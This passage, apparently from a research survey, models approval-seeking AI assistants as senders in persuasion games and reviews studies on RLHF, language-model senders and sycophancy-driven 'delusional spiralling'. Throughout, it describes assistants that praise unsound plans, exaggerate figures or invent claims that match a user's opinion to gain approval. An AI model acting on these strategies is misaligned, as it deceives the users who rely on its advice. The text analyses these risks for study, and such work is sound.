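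A more cautious user receives more accurate advice. If she needs to be 90% sure, the assistant can say "go ahead" for only one bad plan in 21, and she makes the right decision 97% of the time. But by her own standards she gains nothing from the advice. Her threshold implies that backing a bad plan is nine times as bad as missing a good one. Without advice she misses a good plan 30% of the time, and with it she backs a bad one 3.3% of the time, a ninth as often, so the expected harm is the same. A lower threshold brings her preferences closer to the assistant's objective, but she learns less. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that closer alignment can make the best policy less informative.

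The user does gain if she has information the assistant can't see. Suppose she has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. The assistant's best policy, worked out using their method for receivers with private information, is now to praise every sound plan and 18% of unsound ones. Praise leaves her 70% sure before she consults her hunch, which is just enough for her to go ahead even if the hunch is unfavourable. She is right 87% of the time, compared with 70% if she relies on the prior and her hunch alone. The assistant's approval is only 0.43, because it must tell her enough to override her doubts.

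These results assume that the user follows Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also considers people who move only part of the way from their prior to the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The 3/7 policy would not persuade such a user, so the assistant would have to praise fewer unsound plans to persuade her.

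### Ratings that follow the user's feelings

A user may rate an answer by how it makes her feel, regardless of what she then does. Suppose her rating always rises with her belief p that the plan is sound. Any such rating leads to babbling under cheap talk, but when the policy is known in advance, the outcome depends on the shape of the curve relating her rating to p.

| Rating at belief p | Shape | Average rating if she learns nothing | Average rating if she learns the truth | Best policy for the assistant |
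|---|---|---|---|---|
| p² | Convex | 0.09 | 0.30 | Reveal everything |
| p | Linear | 0.30 | 0.30 | Any |
| √p | Concave | 0.55 | 0.30 | Reveal nothing |

With the convex rating, faint hope pleases her very little, so the assistant loses little by telling her when the plan is unsound and gains a lot by telling her when it is sound. With the concave rating, faint hope pleases her almost as much as confidence, so the assistant gets a higher average rating by not telling her either way. The linear rating averages 0.3 under any policy because her belief that the plan is sound always averages 0.3.

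The same curves can describe decisions across many users. If v(p) is the share of users who go ahead at belief p, then v(p) = p² means that most users have high thresholds. A company serving such cautious users would earn the most approval by revealing everything.

In the investment game, the assistant's average loss equals the user's plus b² under any policy, so the assistant does best to reveal the right share θ exactly. This is true for any bias b, even 1/4 or more, where cheap talk conveys nothing.

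Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows when this fails. In the investment game, suppose the assistant's ideal investment is αθ + (1 − α)ω, where ω is a fixed target above 1 and α measures how closely the ideal follows the facts. Apart from terms that no policy can affect, the assistant's average payoff is (2α − 1) times the average square of her estimate. If α is above 1/2, this payoff is convex in her estimate, and the assistant reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, it is concave, and the assistant reveals nothing. At exactly 1/2, the assistant gets the same average payoff from every policy. The target ω doesn't affect which policy is best, however extreme it is, because no policy can raise her average investment.

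An adviser might also withhold information for the user's own good. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study a benevolent expert advising someone whose beliefs affect her well-being directly, as well as through her decisions. The envelope method still works if her welfare replaces the approval the assistant receives.

One case in Lipnowski and Mathevet's 2015 working version is a person who dislikes changing her mind. In the café example, suppose the user gets 1 for the right decision but loses ρ times the distance between her new belief and her prior. If she learns nothing, her welfare is 0.7. If she learns the truth, her belief moves by 0.42 on average, so her welfare is 1 − 0.42ρ. Partial information is never better than both of these options, so the adviser should tell her everything if ρ is below about 0.71 and nothing if it is above.

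An assistant that seeks approval would behave differently if the user rated it before she knew how her decision turned out. Her rating might then reflect only the discomfort, in which case the assistant would do best to stay silent for any positive ρ. With ρ = 0.2, telling her the truth would raise her welfare from 0.7 to 0.92 but lower the rating she gives.

The doctor in Lipnowski and Mathevet's example has a reason to soften bad news, because the patient would rather not be certain of being ill, partly because no available precaution is strong enough for a confirmed illness. With the values from one of their graphs and a 30% chance of illness, the doctor should recommend strict precautions to every ill patient and to about 8% of healthy ones. A patient who hears this recommendation is 85% sure of being ill, so the false alarms leave ill patients some hope. Most healthy patients still learn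 for certain that they are well. The café assistant instead makes good news less reliable and keeps bad news fully reliable.

They also prove that when someone dislikes information but could use it to make a decision, a benevolent adviser can do no better than recommend an action. Giving her the odds as well would add to her discomfort without improving her decision. The result depends on the adviser sharing her interests. An approval-seeking assistant might also say only "go ahead", and the user couldn't tell from the form of the advice whether the assistant was benevolent or seeking approval.

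### A limit on the user's gain

Users usually ask several questions about a plan, and the answers are often related. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models this with a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. The user guesses every bit and earns a point for each correct guess. The assistant sees the whole string and earns a point for each bit the user guesses to be 1, whatever its true value. If each bit stands for a part of a business plan and 1 means "sound", the assistant wants her to judge as many parts as possible to be sound. It commits to a policy that she knows, and when she thinks a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, she can guess 1, as the assistant prefers.

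Let R₀ be the number of bits she gets right on average without advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any policy that is best for the assistant, she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right on average. The advice can therefore close at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. She gets at least half the bits right on average by guessing from the prior, so her score with advice is at most 3/2 of her score without it.

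The proof combines a limit on what the two can earn together with a minimum that the assistant can always secure for itself:

1. For a single bit, add her point for a correct guess to the assistant's point for a guess of 1. The total is at most 2 if the bit is 1 and at most 1 if it is 0. If R and S are their average scores and P is the expected number of 1s in the string, then R + S ≤ n + P.
2. The assistant could draw a second string at random from the prior and show her both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so she can guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, she guesses 1 with probability 2p − p².
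3. No policy can make her guess 1 for that bit with probability above 2p, or above 1 if 2p is larger than 1. Let M be the sum of these maxima over all the bits. The two-string policy always earns at least (M + P)/2, so the assistant's best policy does too.
4. Putting these together, R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2. Since R₀ = n + P − M, the right-hand side equals (n + R₀)/2.

The original café example is the one-bit case. The user's score of 0.7 and the assistant's score of 0.6 add up to 1.3, which equals n + P. Under the bound, the user could score as high as 0.85, but she gets only 0.7.

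If the bits are independent, she gains nothing from longer strings either, because the assistant can apply the café policy to each bit separately and reach the maximum M, which leaves her with exactly R₀. If the bits are nearly independent, her gain is small. When every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities, she gains at most ηn correct answers. For ten questions and η = 0.05, that is half a correct answer.

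When bits are correlated, a message about one changes her beliefs about the others, so the assistant may be unable to leave her exactly undecided about each. In Yachbes and Tardos's six-bit example, only six strings can occur. The string 010111 has probability 0.3, 001000 and 111000 have probability 0.2 each, and 100110, 100011 and 100101 have probability 0.1 each. Without advice she gets 3.1 bits right on average. A best policy for the assistant uses four messages, each of which leaves her with two equally likely strings:

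| Strings still possible | Her guess | Probability of the message | Bits right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100101 or 100110 | 100111 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 001000 or 010111 | 011111 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 100011 or 111000 | 111011 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 010111 or 111000 | 111111 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

She now gets 3.9 bits right, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times her unaided score. The assistant earns 5, and Yachbes and Tardos use linear programming to prove that no policy could earn it more. If it could have handled each bit separately, it would have earned 5.8, and the 0.8 difference equals her gain. The example rules out a general limit of 5/4, but the true limit could be anywhere from 39/31 to 3/2.

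The 3/2 bound limits how much the user can gain but does not guarantee her any gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title. When several policies would earn the assistant the same, it has no reason to pick the one that is best for her. She can be sure only of R₀, because she can always ignore the advice, and she gets no more than that in the café example or with independent questions. The model also assumes that the assistant knows every answer, and her gain could be even smaller if it doesn't.

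### What commitment adds

The café example has the same payoffs throughout, so one can compare the different forms of communication directly.

| Form of communication | Average approval | User right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 70% |
| Verifiable disclosure | 0.3 | 100% |
| Known policy, chosen freely | 0.6 | 70% |
| Known policy that treats all unsound plans alike | 0.3 | 100% |

A sender that can commit in advance to any policy does at least as well as under any other form of communication. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) uses this fact to set an upper limit on how well a sender can do through verifiable disclosure. The user may well prefer disclosure. In the café example, commitment doubles the assistant's approval compared with disclosure, but the user, who is always right under disclosure, is then right only as often as with no advice.

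Sometimes commitment changes only how the receiver responds. In Lipnowski and Ravid's think-tank example, the think tank's best policy under commitment is the one it already follows in its best cheap-talk equilibrium. Under cheap talk, the lawmaker has to reject half of the recommendations for the think tank's favourite reform, or the think tank would recommend it every time. Under commitment he can accept them all, which raises the think tank's average payoff from 1 to 5/3. The lawmaker gains nothing, since he is indifferent about the recommendations he rejects under cheap talk.

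Lipnowski and Ravid also show that, with finitely many states and actions and for almost every prior, a sender with state-independent approval would earn strictly more with commitment unless cheap talk already gives it the highest possible payoff. In the café example with a prior of 0.7, approval is 1 even without advice, so commitment can't raise it.

Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, allow the sender's payoff to depend on the state as well. They prove that, apart from coincidences in the payoffs, commitment has no value exactly when some best policy under commitment involves no randomness. Such a policy needs no commitment if the user strictly prefers one action after each message. If the assistant preferred the action that follows a different message in some state, it could raise its payoff by sending that message slightly more often in that state,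 without changing the user's responses. The original policy would then not have been the best. So the assistant must already be sending the message it likes most in every state, as it would without commitment.

The result requires the user to have finitely many actions. In the investment game, she can adjust her investment by any small amount, so the assistant would exaggerate if it were free to, even though its best policy under commitment reveals θ.

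If both parties always want the same thing, or always want opposite things, commitment has no value. Kamenica and Lin also calculate how often commitment has no value when every combination of payoffs is equally likely. With two actions, the share is at least a quarter, and it approaches a quarter as the number of states grows. With three actions, it approaches 1/27.

Randomness also lets the café assistant keep the user at 50%. If it had to treat all unsound plans alike, it could praise every one of them or none. Praising them all would leave her at her prior and earn nothing, so it would praise none and reveal the truth. Kamenica and Lin compare this to a school that must give the same grade to students who are alike in every relevant respect. Such a rule would be hard to enforce for an assistant that reads whole business plans, because it could praise only the unsound plans that mentioned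 a family recipe. If these made up 3/7 of the unsound plans, a user who didn't know about the pattern would be no better off than if the assistant had chosen at random.

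## What senders trained by reward do in simulations and tests

An assistant that cannot commit to a policy sends whatever messages its training has rewarded. Training works by trial and error, so it may not lead to any of the equilibria in the earlier sections. Economists have simulated this kind of learning in the investment game. Other researchers have used language models as senders, either by describing the payoff in a prompt or by training on it.

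### A table of messages and payoffs

The learning sender of Calvano and colleagues, a table with one entry for each pair of state and message, uses *Q-learning*, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. When it sends message m in state x and receives a payoff u, it updates the entry Q(x, m):

Q(x, m) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, m) + α · u

The learning rate α is 0.05 in the simulations. The algorithm picks each message with a probability proportional to e^(Q(x, m)/τ), where τ is the *temperature*. At a high temperature it tries all messages about equally often, and as the temperature falls it increasingly picks the message with the highest Q(x, m). It always picks a small share ε of its messages completely at random, so it keeps trying all of them.

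The user always knows the current policy, so after each message she invests the average of the states that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each is. Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles under these conditions, it settles close to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Their proof doesn't show whether learning settles or which equilibrium it approaches.

### With shared interests, babbling unravels

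Suppose first that the bias is zero and that there are 21 possible shares, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Training starts from babbling, where the assistant sends each message equally often in every state and the user invests 50% whatever she reads.

Suppose a chance fluctuation doubles the frequency of one message when the right share is 20%. The average state behind that message falls slightly, so the user invests 48.6% after it. This is slightly better for an assistant that knows the right share is 20% and slightly worse for one that knows it is 80%. The entry for the message therefore rises in low states and falls in high ones. The message becomes a clearer sign of a low share, and the user's investment after it falls further. Babbling is an equilibrium, but even the smallest fluctuation starts a process that leads away from it.

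The process works only if the user responds to weak statistical patterns in the messages. If she kept investing 50% after every message, all messages would get the same reward and the learning algorithm would have nothing to reinforce.

The same pressure rules out many other uninformative equilibria. Calvano and colleagues show that a language can survive learning only if it meets three conditions: states that share a message must be neighbours, the middle state must have its own message, and adjacent groups of states that share a message can differ in size by at most one. They use these conditions to derive a minimum for how much the user learns, on a scale where 0 is the payoff without advice and 1 is the payoff under full revelation.

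With 21 states the minimum is 0.98. One can reproduce it by building the coarsest language that the three conditions allow. The middle state and its two neighbours each have their own message, and the other states share messages in groups of two, three and then four towards either end. This language has only nine messages for 21 states, but the average squared error is about 2% of what it would be without advice. The high score depends on a decision in which near misses do little harm. This language would not help a user who needed to know whether the right share was 0% or 15%.

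In 1,000 simulated runs that began from babbling, final scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995. In another 1,000 runs that began from full revelation, they ranged from 0.985 to 0.997. No run ended at 1, so even an assistant that began by revealing everything lost some precision.

### How experimenting blocks full revelation

The loss comes from the experimentation the assistant needs in order to learn. Suppose that early in training one message in five is random. The user can't tell which, so after the message for share x she invests 0.8x + 0.1, a weighted average of x and the overall mean. If the true share is 25%, an honest report leads her to invest 30%, while a report of 20% leads her to invest 26%, which is closer to the true share. Because the assistant shares her interests, it learns to understate low shares to offset her caution.

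At the bottom of the scale, the assistant has no lower message to send. The message for 0% leads her to invest 10%, the lowest amount the assistant can get her to invest. That message is the best available for shares of 0%, 5% and 10%, so the assistant sends it for all three. The same happens in reverse at the top of the scale.

When several states share a message, that grouping can itself be an equilibrium, so it may outlast the conditions that produced it. In the simulations the random share ends at only 0.1%, which would shift the user's investment by at most 0.05 percentage points. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the algorithm forms these groups during early, heavy experimentation and then gets stuck. When they lowered the temperature very slowly, it nearly always reached full revelation.

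### With a bias, the language keeps changing

Calvano and colleagues prove that no policy is stable under learning if the bias b is more than half the gap between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states. With a bias this large, every equilibrium groups states together, so the assistant has more messages than meanings, and the spare messages make the equilibrium unstable. If several messages share a meaning, small differences between them grow, as they do under babbling. If a message is unused, the assistant sends it only in random experiments, and the user invests 50% when she sees it. An assistant with a bias of 0.1 that knows the right share is 40% wants her to invest exactly 50%, so it starts using the spare message and the equilibrium breaks down.

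The simulations used biases of 0.1 and 0.2. In a typical run, one or more groups of states at the top of the scale each kept a single shared message. Below them, the assistant came close to revealing the state, but its messages kept changing meaning. In each state, it got a higher investment by sending the message for a higher state, and that message then came to mean a lower one. The lowest message eventually fell out of use, the user went back to reading it as 50%, and the assistant began using it for a state near the middle. The paper compares this pattern to an escalator.

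Both sides earned more from this shifting language than from the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium, which is possible because the language is not an equilibrium. The assistant could always profit from some further exaggeration, but the user adjusts her interpretation as fast as the assistant exaggerates, so she invests the right amount on average. As in the static game, the assistant's average loss is then hers plus b². Exaggeration gains the assistant nothing on average, and both sides benefit from the extra detail in its messages.

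Slow cooling helped when interests matched, but it lowers the sender's payoff when there is a bias. A developer who isn't sure whether the reward is biased therefore can't simply choose the slowest cooling schedule.

How much of this applies to RLHF depends mostly on the user. Calvano and colleagues extend their results to a receiver who is still learning, provided that she learns faster than the sender. No user tracks an assistant's policy that closely, and the reward model in RLHF does not adapt during training. Each entry in the table also changes separately, whereas training a language model to praise one weak plan probably affects how it describes others. A language model also starts with words that already mean something. When Calvano and colleagues added a small cost for departing from a message's natural meaning, or some users who took messages literally, the same patterns appeared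 but the language stayed close to its natural vocabulary. In an assistant, inflation would then mean that "promising" slowly comes to describe mediocre plans, and a new word describes the plans that "promising" used to describe.

### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) replace the all-knowing user with a receiver that, like the sender, learns by updating a table. The receiver starts without knowing the sender's policy, and its table estimates what each action earns after each message. The game has six states, six messages and eleven possible actions, and both players experiment less and less until they stop. Condorelli and Furlan run 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

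The language converged in every baseline run, usually within a million rounds. Most runs ended at an equilibrium, and in the rest neither side could have gained more than a trivial amount by changing its behaviour.

The sender revealed less information as its bias rose. With six states, full revelation is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, and above 0.3 babbling is the only equilibrium. Between those values, the two tables ended in either the most informative equilibrium or the next one down, switching at biases where the sender was close to indifferent between the two. Below 0.1, less information got through than the theory allows, and full revelation occurred only when the bias was almost zero. More experimentation brought the results closer to the most informative equilibrium.

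This partly answers which equilibrium to expect, a question that refinements left unsettled. Chen and colleagues had to assume small departures from cheap talk to single out the most informative equilibrium, while learning with these tables gets near it without any reasoning about beliefs. In both sets of simulations, babbling did not persist when a better equilibrium was available.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a biased sender settles because they make different assumptions about spare messages. In Calvano and colleagues' model, an unused message always means 50%, which gives the sender a reason to use it in some state. Condorelli and Furlan found that their receiver learned responses to redundant messages that gave the sender no reason to send them. Experimentation then died out, so those responses stayed the same. Which case is closer to an assistant depends on whether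 developers keep training it on new user reactions or freeze it after one round.

In one less reassuring result, when low states were more common than high ones, the receiver ended up worse off than if she had ignored the sender, and the sender ended up better off. This cannot happen in equilibrium, because the receiver can always ignore the sender. The researchers have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that ties between equally good actions caused it. It is a single case, but it shows that a receiver who learns by trial and error lacks the protection that the theory gives to a rational one.

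### Language models told to play the sender

A language model can play the investment game without training, because a prompt can describe the payoffs. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for one message to the receiver. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The study logged 39,569 calls. The researchers excluded Llama-3.3-70B from the pooled results because it broke the required format too often.

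In equilibrium, a sender with a bias of 0.04 would name one of four intervals. The models instead announced a number, typically the state plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so these reports reveal nearly everything. The first two columns of figures below give the study's measure of information, where 1 is full revelation and 0 is babbling. The last two, calculated with the formulas from the investment game, compare a user who believes the inflated number with a user in the best equilibrium.

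| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium | Loss of a user who believes the number | User's loss in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0064 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0144 | 0.035 |

At these biases, even the credulous user does better than a rational user in equilibrium, because a small constant error hurts her less than a vague answer. Adding the bias to the truth is the best strategy against someone who takes numbers literally, since it gets the sender exactly what it wants unless the true share is so high that the sum would exceed 100%. The models may have assumed such a reader, or they may have just combined the two numbers in the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. People also reveal more than equilibrium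 allows in laboratory versions of the game, according to work by Cai and Wang cited in the paper.

### Able to be vague, but not inclined to be

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether the models could have played the equilibrium by telling them how many intervals it has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. With a bias of 0.04, the upper two cuts in GPT-5.5's messages were at 0.1803 and 0.5118, compared with 0.18 and 0.51 in theory.

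A model might produce these intervals by remembering a textbook formula, so as a check, the models were also asked for two more intervals than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave the true equilibrium intervals in 9 to 35% of messages. The other models did this in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly replied with labels such as "Interval 9", so it is unclear whether its success with the correct hint reflects a real calculation.

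None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium unprompted, although they answered correctly in 41 of 45 tests when asked directly which action each side would prefer given the payoffs.

The authors point out that vague messages would not have helped the senders. The receiver is a statistical procedure fitted afterwards to the messages and the true states, so it corrects for any constant exaggeration. A sender with a bias b of 0.04 therefore loses b², or 0.0016, if it reveals everything, and about 0.015 if it uses the equilibrium intervals. Vague messages are the best choice only against a receiver who already expects them. Giving the models the correct number of intervals increased their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

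The study therefore provides little evidence about what the models would do if vagueness raised their payoff, and even less about what training would make them do. The payoff in the prompt described a role, and the models received no feedback from which to learn which messages would raise it. RLHF, by contrast, changes a model's weights, and the model need not be told about the reward. The capability result carries over better, since it shows that some current models can work out or recall a strategically vague message when someone points them towards it.

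Two mistakes in the original analysis nearly led to publication of the opposite finding about capability. The first was in the procedure for interpreting messages, which took the first number in each message and fitted a single line from those numbers to the states. This worked for plain numbers, but it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the procedure classified it as a sender with two intervals and an information score of 0.17. Treating each type of message separately raised the score to 0.54. The second mistake had prevented the procedure from counting more than two intervals.

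They caught the problem by checking the text of the messages without a fitted model. A similar error could affect any study that uses a trained reader to judge how informative an assistant is. A weak reader makes a clear message look like babbling, and a reader fitted to thousands of examples with known answers may extract information that no user would notice.

### Language models trained to persuade

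Other experiments do train the sender. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one model, the sender, argues for claims taken from debate sites and similar sources, and another, the receiver, states its position on a seven-point scale. The more the receiver agrees at the end, the higher the sender's reward, regardless of the claim's merits. This is state-independent approval, as in the café example.

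The sender, a small model called Llama-3.2-3B, trained on about 2,700 claims against a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average movement towards agreement, in points, before and after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second algorithm gave similar results.

| Receiver | One message, before | One message, after | Three rounds, before | Three rounds, after |
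|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training made the sender more persuasive against all three receivers, including two it had not trained with, so the gains did not come only from a quirk of its training partner. These gains are small compared with the other differences. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no special training for the task, moved Llama-3.1-8B by 1.27 points in three rounds, and the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B by more than a point with a single message.

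That last figure suggests that these receivers are far from the ones in the theory. A Bayesian receiver who knew that the sender always argues in favour would discount its arguments, so her estimate would not change on average. The paper builds on Bayesian persuasion, but the sender doesn't commit to a policy and the receiver never sees one. Debate claims also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether training made the sender less informative. The authors interpret the trained messages as more informative and better calibrated. This is possible, because a sender rewarded only for agreement may still use good evidence when it persuades.

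Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to play a prosecutor who tries to raise a court's belief in the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor presents evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models were trained either against a Bayesian court only or against a mixture that included courts that cling to their first impression or overreact to evidence. Senders trained against the mixture changed beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than the others, even when GPT-5-mini played the court.

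The court in this game eventually sees all the evidence, so the sender can gain an advantage only through presentation. Case studies suggest that senders stressed causal links, anticipated counterarguments and handled weak evidence with more care. The order of the evidence also affected the verdicts of language models that played the court, even when they were prompted to reason as Bayesians. The disclosure models rule out such effects because they treat two presentations of the same facts as equivalent. A reward model fitted to many raters also reflects a mixture of reasoning habits, so RLHF may encourage the same presentation skills.

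A third approach builds the missing commitment into the game. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) search for better prompts for both players, such as a professor who writes recommendation letters and the employer who reads them, without changing the models' weights. The receiver sees the sender's policy, and the rules require that following the sender's advice be worthwhile. Li and colleagues report that the search then reproduces the known results of Bayesian persuasion. Because the rules impose the commitment, this is evidence that language models can carry out such a policy, but not that training on approval would lead to one.

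### Approval alone, and a receiver who lags behind

The two simulated learning senders had payoffs that rewarded some accuracy, but the café reward includes nothing for accuracy. If approval depends only on what the user does, a given message earns the same reward in every state. The table entries for that message therefore all drift towards the same number, and the sender ends up choosing messages in the same way whether or not the plan is sound. A chance link between a message and the state fades instead of growing. This holds however quickly the user adapts, so learning from approval alone leads to babbling even where learning from a biased reward that partly favours accuracy does not.

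RLHF differs helpfully from the table because its penalty for drifting keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If the starting model praises 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, praise leaves the café user 66% sure that her plan is sound, and she is right 83% of the time if she follows the advice. If the model is then trained with β = 3 on a reward that gives praise one point more than criticism, it praises 99% of sound plans and 83% of unsound ones, according to the formula from Shapira and colleagues.

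The frozen reward model still favours praise, but a user who keeps trusting praise is now right only 41% of the time. A user who knows the new policy is only 34% sure, after hearing praise, that going ahead is right. She therefore stops going ahead and is right 70% of the time, the same as without an assistant.

If the developers then collect new ratings from users who have caught on, praise no longer earns any approval. Retraining the original model on those ratings would leave it unchanged, and its praise would again deserve trust until the next round of ratings rewarded praise. This cycle resembles the one in the simulations, but it is much worse for the user because she follows bad advice until she notices the change, whereas in the simulations she understood each change in the language at once. Similarly, Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver in their model learned more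 slowly than the sender, the sender would over-correct against an outdated response, and communication could collapse into babbling.

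## What users come to believe

An assistant that praises every café plan does not harm an *informed* user, who accounts for its motives and is right 70% of the time, the same as without it. A *naive* user takes the praise at face value and always goes ahead. Approval is then 1, the highest possible, but she is right only 30% of the time, much less often than without the assistant.

Naive users also change the assistant's incentives. If even one user in a hundred is naive, praising an unsound plan gets slightly more approval than criticising it, so training on approval favours praising every plan.

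### Exaggeration that informed users can decode

When the assistant wants only a limited exaggeration, the presence of naive users can make its messages more informative. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add naive receivers to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the investment game, suppose that a share α of users invest whatever figure m the assistant announces, and that the assistant wants the average investment to be θ + b. If informed users can work out θ from the message, they invest θ. The naive users must then invest enough to raise the average by b:

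(1 − α)θ + αm = θ + b, so m = θ + b/α

With b = 0.04 and half of users naive, the assistant adds eight percentage points to the truth. Informed users subtract them and invest the right share. The assistant has no reason to exaggerate further, because the average investment is already at its preferred level. A positive bias therefore no longer rules out full revelation, as it did when all users were informed.

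Naive users pay for this, and each of them pays more when there are fewer of them. The table uses a bias of 0.04.

| Share of users who are naive | Exaggeration | Loss of a naive user | Average loss of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 points | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 8 points | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 20 points | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 40 points | 0.160 | 0.016 |

A user who gets no advice loses 0.083 on average, so the naive user in the last row would be much better off without the assistant. The first row matches how language models played the sender in the study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues.

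The same formula applies when the assistant talks to one user and doesn't know which kind she is. More exaggeration would bring an informed user's investment closer to what the assistant wants, but a naive user already invests more than the assistant wants and would invest even more. Kartik and colleagues note that the user need not be naive, as long as the sender thinks she might be.

The formula assumes the assistant can always announce a higher number, but nobody can invest more than 100% of her savings. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, construct an equilibrium for messages with an upper limit. The sender reveals low states exactly but groups high states into intervals, because it has no room left to exaggerate them. The fully revealed range grows with the share of naive receivers. Teaching some users to be sceptical can therefore reduce what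 everyone else learns, whereas reducing the sender's bias widens the fully revealed range.

The result also requires that user approval be highest at a particular amount of exaggeration. If approval always rises with the user's investment, as in the café example, the assistant announces 100% in every state, and informed users learn nothing from the announcement.

### A conversation that feeds on the user's own opinion

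In these models the assistant speaks once. Real users talk to an assistant for hours, and what they say affects its replies. Chandra and colleagues built their simulations to study one possible result, which they call *delusional spiralling*, in which a user becomes very confident of an outlandish belief over a long conversation. They cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project.

Their user wants to know which of two states is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

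1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately sees two data points, such as news stories. Each one points to the true state with probability 3/5 and to the false state with probability 2/5.
3. With probability π, the *sycophancy rate*, the assistant makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two data points at random and reports it truthfully.
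4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, given how she thinks the assistant chooses its replies.

The user starts out 50% confident in the false state. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if her confidence ever reached 99%.

The naive user thinks every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies her odds on the side it supports by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. To become 99% confident in the false side, she needs twelve more replies supporting it than supporting the true side. With an impartial assistant, this happens by chance in slightly under 0.8% of conversations.

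Sycophancy raises the risk because her opinion influences the evidence she gets. If she believes the false state with probability p and the assistant may invent claims, the next reply supports the false state with probability

0.4(1 − π) + πp

With π = 0.5, the probability of a misleading reply is 45% when she is undecided (p = 0.5), 50% when p = 0.6 and 65% when p = 0.9. One misleading reply raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, and above 0.6 the conversation tends to push her further from the truth. With π = 0.1, the probability of a misleading reply never exceeds 46%, so the replies still tend to correct her, but more slowly.

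Chandra and colleagues repeated the simulation with an assistant that could select facts but not invent them, and with a user who knew the assistant might be sycophantic.

| Assistant | User | Risk of a catastrophic spiral |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Naive | Above the impartial baseline at every π from 0.1, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
| True facts only | Naive | Lower, but above the baseline from π = 0.1 and rising with π |
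| May invent facts | Informed | Much lower; above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 |
| True facts only | Informed | Lower than for the naive user, but above the baseline from π = 0.2 and rising with π |

The figure in the first row is 50% because an assistant with π = 1 never conveys anything about the world. The user becomes convinced of whichever opinion she stated first.

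Banning the assistant from inventing facts helps because it sometimes has no data point that supports the user's opinion. When she states the false opinion, at least one of the two data points supports it 64% of the time. With π = 0.5, replies under the ban tend to push her further from the truth only once she is about 92% sure of the false state, compared with 60% when the assistant can invent facts. But with ten data points instead of two, at least one would support her false opinion 99% of the time, and the ban would provide almost no protection.

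Another simulation used an assistant that invented claims at random instead of to please the user. It also caused spirals, but at every π above 0 it put naive users at less risk than the sycophantic assistant did. Some of the sycophantic assistant's harm therefore comes from tailoring its replies to the user's opinion, in addition to the harm done by false claims.

### What the informed user doesn't know

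The informed user knows how both kinds of reply are produced but still runs a higher risk than she would with an impartial assistant. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion. The comparison can mislead because the receiver in that model knows the policy exactly, while the informed user doesn't know π or which replies are sycophantic. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and she tries to learn π and the state of the world together.

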